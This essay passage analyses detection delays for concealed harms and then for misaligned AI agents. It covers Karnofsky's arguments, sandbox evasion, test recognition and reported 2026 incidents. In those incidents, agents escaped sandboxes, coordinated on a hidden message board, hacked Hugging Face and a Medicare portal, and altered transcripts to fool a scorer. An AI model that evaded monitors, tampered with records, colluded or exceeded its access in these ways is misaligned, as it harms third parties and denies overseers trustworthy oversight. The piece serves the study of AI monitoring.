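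Outsiders can't check whether a secret monitor works, and if somebody leaks the list of monitors, the agency may go on trusting readings that are no longer reliable. A secret monitor also deters nobody unless people know that such monitors exist. A sensible compromise is for the agency to announce that it watches two traces out of 20, without saying which two. It can also change the two from time to time, which limits the damage from a leak. This is similar to the result for inspection games, where the inspector gains by announcing the odds of a visit while keeping the dates hidden.

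Random timing similarly makes it harder to know when to hide, and it works well against a violator who has to stop before an inspection and restart afterwards. But it would not have caught Volkswagen, because the software responded to the test procedure and would have detected a surprise test as easily as a planned one. The EPA needed tests that a car could not distinguish from normal use, such as an ordinary journey on a randomly chosen road. Software that can't detect a test has to leave the emissions controls either on or off in both situations, so either the car is clean on the road or the test records its high emissions.

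Archives force a concealer to anticipate future tests as well as current ones. If a laboratory discards a doper's sample after one test, the doper only has to beat that test. If it keeps the sample for ten years, and each year brings a 10% chance of a new method that would reveal the drug, the doper has a 65% chance of being exposed in that time. Storage is usually cheap compared with testing, and the laboratory can wait to see which methods are worth using.

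Archives also speed up an investigation once somebody suspects a problem. The xz project keeps a public history of every change to its source code, so when Freund found something wrong, he could identify when the disguised files had been added and which later changes went with them. He published these findings in his first report.

But an archive can't reveal a harm until somebody invents the new test, so it is poorly suited to harms that must be stopped within months. It deters concealment only if the concealer cares about being exposed years later. An athlete with a long career and a reputation to protect probably does, but one who plans to retire after the Games may not.

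The archive must also be out of the concealer's reach. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials secretly opened sealed bottles at night and replaced athletes' urine with clean urine collected months earlier. No future test could have found steroids in those bottles. The scheme became public about two years later, when the laboratory's former director described it to journalists. Investigators then examined the stored bottles and found scratches inside the caps and, in some samples, more salt than human urine can contain. Someone had added table salt to make the clean urine match the original samples, apparently without expecting anyone to measure the salt.

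## Which delays misaligned AI systems produce

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues something its developers and users did not intend. The main worry is about *agents*, AI models that can run programs, browse websites and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A misaligned agent can produce all three kinds of delay. The delay comes from inertia if training rewards a bad habit months before the habit does visible damage. It comes from sparse measurement if the developer runs billions of tasks and reads few of the records. It comes from concealment if the agent hides what it is doing.

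In two well-documented incidents from mid-2026, most of the delay arose because nobody was reading the records, or because people received a warning and let the work continue. Much of the writing on AI risk, by contrast, is about concealment.

### Better behaviour or better hiding

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines developers who notice that their AI systems sometimes deceive them, for example by falsifying a measure of a website's speed instead of making the site faster. The developers change the training and then see fewer incidents. The systems may have become more honest, become better at deceiving, or learned to deceive only when nobody is likely to catch them. Karnofsky calls this the *Lance Armstrong problem*, after the cyclist who passed many drug tests while doping.

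More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Suppose a model cheats on 100 training tasks, crudely on 90 and subtly on 10, and a monitor catches 90% of the crude cheats and 10% of the subtle ones, or 82 in all. If further training removes only the cheats that the monitor caught, 18 remain, half of them subtle, and the monitor would catch 9. After another round, 9 remain, and the monitor would catch fewer than 2. Cheating has fallen by 91%, but the share of remaining cheats that the monitor catches has also fallen, from 82% to 18%.

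Subtle cheats can survive training even if the model has no plan to hide them. Training against a monitor removes the cheats that the monitor detects and leaves the rest, just as weeding a paddy leaves the weeds that look like rice. Developers can limit the problem by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only to measure.

Karnofsky also describes a *King Lear problem*. Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom, and an AI system might similarly behave well only while people can still shut it down. Karnofsky compares this to Volkswagen's cars, but investigators could test those in normal driving. Nobody can safely test for the worst outcomes this directly, because that would mean giving an AI system a real opportunity to take power.

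He suggests some partial answers, including auditing models at random, with extra effort to catch deception, and studying their internal workings. A model might arrange its internal workings to mislead researchers, but he thinks this would be quite a bit harder than behaving deceptively.

### The lesson from malware

Malicious software has a long record of hiding its behavior from the analysts who examine it, and *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) applies that record to AI agents. Analysts often run a suspicious program in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Malware writers responded by making their programs check for signs of a sandbox and behave harmlessly if they found any. Analysts then made their sandboxes more realistic, malware writers looked for subtler signs, and after decades neither side has won.

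Aonzo and colleagues expect that better monitoring of AI agents may similarly lead them to move from obvious violations to actions with an innocent explanation. The agents would then still be evading the monitoring, but in a different way. The researchers think this becomes plausible when an agent works over many steps, can investigate its surroundings, and is more likely to be useful to its developers or remain in service if it appears safe. The agent doesn't need malicious intentions or even a stable goal for this to happen.

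The analogy between malware and AI agents is imperfect. People study each new detector and rewrite malware to evade it, while an agent has to work out the evasion itself or acquire it in training. But an agent can read a description of its test and reason about what the examiner will look for, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, whereas malware can only run the checks that somebody wrote for it.

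### Testing a system that may adapt

The evidence that models could do this is still preliminary. Aonzo and colleagues cite studies in which language models could often distinguish tests from real use, and another study in which this ability grew with model size. They also cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests of particular abilities.

When a model can recognise tests, even a large number of clean results can be little evidence that it behaves well. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, it misbehaves in 1% of all tests, and there is a 37% chance that it misbehaves in none of 100 tests. If more realistic tests reduce recognition to 50%, that chance falls to 0.6%. Developers would need about 510 of the original tests to reduce it as much.

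Aonzo and colleagues therefore recommend running the same task in several set-ups and reporting the worst result. Suppose the model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises four set-ups as tests 90% of the time and a fifth only 30% of the time, it will misbehave in 1% of runs in each of the first four and 7% in the fifth. The average is 2.2%, but the worst result, 7%, is much closer to the true rate of 10%.

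They also recommend letting agents use systems that look real while blocking any irreversible action, and repeating audits at unpredictable times after release. Developers should treat an agent's attempts to investigate its test environment as a warning sign. These measures require more resources than a standard test, but they are useful even if the model is hiding nothing, because realistic tests are also better at finding ordinary mistakes.

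### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Researchers now have much better evidence than they had when Karnofsky wrote his essay. At the time, they had few AI systems that seemed to deceive their supervisors, and he compared their work to studying human medicine using only mice.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. It ran the agents in sandboxes and, to measure their full ability, switched off some of its usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

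Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise in its security data, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. It cut off the intruders on 13 July, so its detection lag was less than three days, and it told the public on 16 July. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that staffing caused some of the delay.

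Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents on OpenAI's systems. Investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its own agents. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after.

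But OpenAI had received warnings about the agents' behaviour much earlier. Since 12 May, agents had been leaving messages for one another on a server meant only to supply them with software. An internal team saw some of this around 26 May, along with unauthorised internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

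The volume of the agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI investigated again and took the server offline, eight days after the June alert. The people in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

OpenAI's detection lag for the June compromise was about a day, and most of the delay after that was response lag. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Another sensor on the server might not have shortened the delay, because the same staff might have set aside its alert too.

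OpenAI's repairs also did not last long. The company blocked the routes the agents had used and brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July. About 47 hours later, agents had reached the internet again, and they soon found a new way to exchange messages on the same server. This resembles displacement, although the agents moved because the old routes no longer worked, not to avoid being seen. In either case, a defender who closes one route at a time has the problem that agents can find another.

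OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It had focused on agents that write code for its staff and paid less attention to research runs like these. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for.

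The rule that accompanies the new system may matter more than the system itself. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff had an alert and let the test continue. The rule will be hard to follow if false alarms are common, because each one could interrupt legitimate research.

### Warning signs in training

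Part of the delay was inertial, because the model most responsible for the attack had learned some of its habits in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that agents had become more likely to try to probe systems outside the task and to share information they were not supposed to share.

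If OpenAI had tracked these measures during training, it could have seen the problem growing before any agent attacked an outside company. This is like measuring the Earth's energy imbalance instead of waiting for the temperature to rise.

Another early sign, even easier to measure, was that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks, some of which were probably impossible, made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer can count unsolved tasks without monitoring agents. Removing the impossible ones would have removed much of the reason to cheat.

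### What the agents tried to hide

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They used AI models to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

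The agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task and joined in anyway, although Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that they might not have considered it cheating.

The agents did try to deceive the automated scorer. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a code as proof that it had broken into the target program. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce these codes without breaking in. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained code, so they looked for ways to make the transcripts appear legitimate. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in some places. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues saw were small, and the agents' stated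 aim was always to fool the scorer rather than a person.

In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had obtained the codes, and they could have submitted the ones they had. Instead they spent days looking for ways around a check that did not exist, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents changed their behaviour because they believed something was monitoring them, which supports premise 3. The change can also be for the worse, since submitting a false code would have spoiled a test result, while the attack compromised another company's systems.

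By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. If the check had been real, it would probably have stopped most of them from getting credit for cheating. A monitor can work well and still push the activity somewhere more harmful.

The two reports seem to disagree about how far the tampering went. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may cover different runs, and the steps agents took to prepare the alterations remained visible. The difference still matters because a monitor that reads records the agent can change is in the same position as the board of the failed Oklahoma bank.

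The 7% figure is probably too low. The automated search that produced it missed several cases that Wijk and colleagues knew about, and they could not rule out more sophisticated tampering. The evidence about the agents' motives is stronger, because the agents seemed unconcerned that anyone might read their reasoning. This may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so the models have had little reason to learn to disguise them.

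### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent accessed files without authorisation, but that OpenAI found no evidence it had seen patient records.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests. These refusals were evidence of the intrusion, but nobody noticed it at the time. The government is investigating why its systems failed to detect it. OpenAI discovered the intrusion only when it reviewed past activity after the Hugging Face attack.

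Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the later dates from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The agency's staff saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the e-mail arrived.

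The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the intrusion to the e-mail. For OpenAI, up to 55 of those days were detection lag and at least 29 were disclosure lag. For the Australian government, all 84 were detection lag. Tom's Hardware also reports that OpenAI has a slower process for publishing incidents that affect other organisations. Publishing a security flaw before the owner fixes it could help other attackers, which is a good reason to delay telling the public but does not explain a delay in telling the owner.

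These accounts show no sign that the agent hid what it had done. The evidence is weaker than for Hugging Face, where outside investigators read the agents' reasoning, but the simplest explanation is that nobody was looking. More monitoring is the right remedy. The portal's operators could have set an alarm for repeated refusals, and OpenAI could have reviewed the agent's records within hours instead of weeks. Either change might have removed most of the 55 days, but neither would have made OpenAI send the e-mail sooner once it knew.

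### Clumsy failures or early versions of something worse

These incidents can be read as showing that misaligned AI systems are clumsy and easy to see. The agents were so active that they crashed a server, and they described their plans in writing and left tens of thousands of messages behind. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent had been somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". If that reading is right, developers mainly need to look at more of the records and respond faster.

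Others expect AI systems to become much better at concealment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes how safety methods could fail unnoticed once AI systems far exceed human abilities, although Karnofsky is not confident that such systems will be dangerous in this way.

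The Hugging Face evidence supports part of each view. The agents did not seem to hide from people, but they had little reason to, because a program scored the test they were trying to pass. When they thought a program would check their transcripts, hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive it. So they had some of the skills needed to hide from people, and an agent that expected a person to stop it might use those skills against that person.

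Known incidents also tend to be the visible ones, so examining the agents' reasoning provides better evidence than counting discovered plots. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether agents took steps to deceive people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues investigated concealment but not whether the agents would have done something worse. If investigators asked both questions after every serious incident, they could see whether concealment was becoming more common.

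### What greater capability would change

The objection that hiding is difficult would probably weaken as AI systems improve, because a capable agent could produce consistent false records quickly and with little effort. Accomplices may also be less of a risk. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it, and neither company learned of the attack from an agent, perhaps partly because the agents had no obvious way to report it. Developers could give agents a way to report one another and train them to use it, which would make large conspiracies riskier.

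For now, hiding a plan is also harder because current agents do much of their planning in writing. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason. As long as difficult plans require long written reasoning, an agent hiding a plan has to plan less or write something misleading. If future models could do the same planning without writing it down, chain-of-thought monitoring would reveal much less.

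Greater capability would affect some independent monitors more than others. On 19 July, agents took control of part of OpenAI's research computing system. Monitors running on that system could have failed together, however different they were. OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls and warns that models may attack those controls. AI models also share many errors, which limits the benefit of using several as monitors. Records that another organisation keeps on its own computers are harder to reach, although the attack on Hugging Face shows that this protection also has limits.

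Unexpected sensors would probably lose their value fastest. The crash on 4 July exposed the agents by accident, much as slow logins exposed the xz backdoor, but an agent that foresaw the crash could have avoided it by sending fewer messages. Archives should stay useful longer, because later and more capable models could search them. But the review that uncovered the Medicare intrusion took weeks, which could be too slow if the point of no return is near.

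More capable AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face used a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and estimates that this took hours instead of days. It ran the model on its own computers because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked its requests, which contained real attack material. Faster analysis should shorten delays like the one at the Medicare portal, where the evidence was available but nobody had read it. It would help less against an agent that knew how the analysis worked and could keep evidence out of the records.
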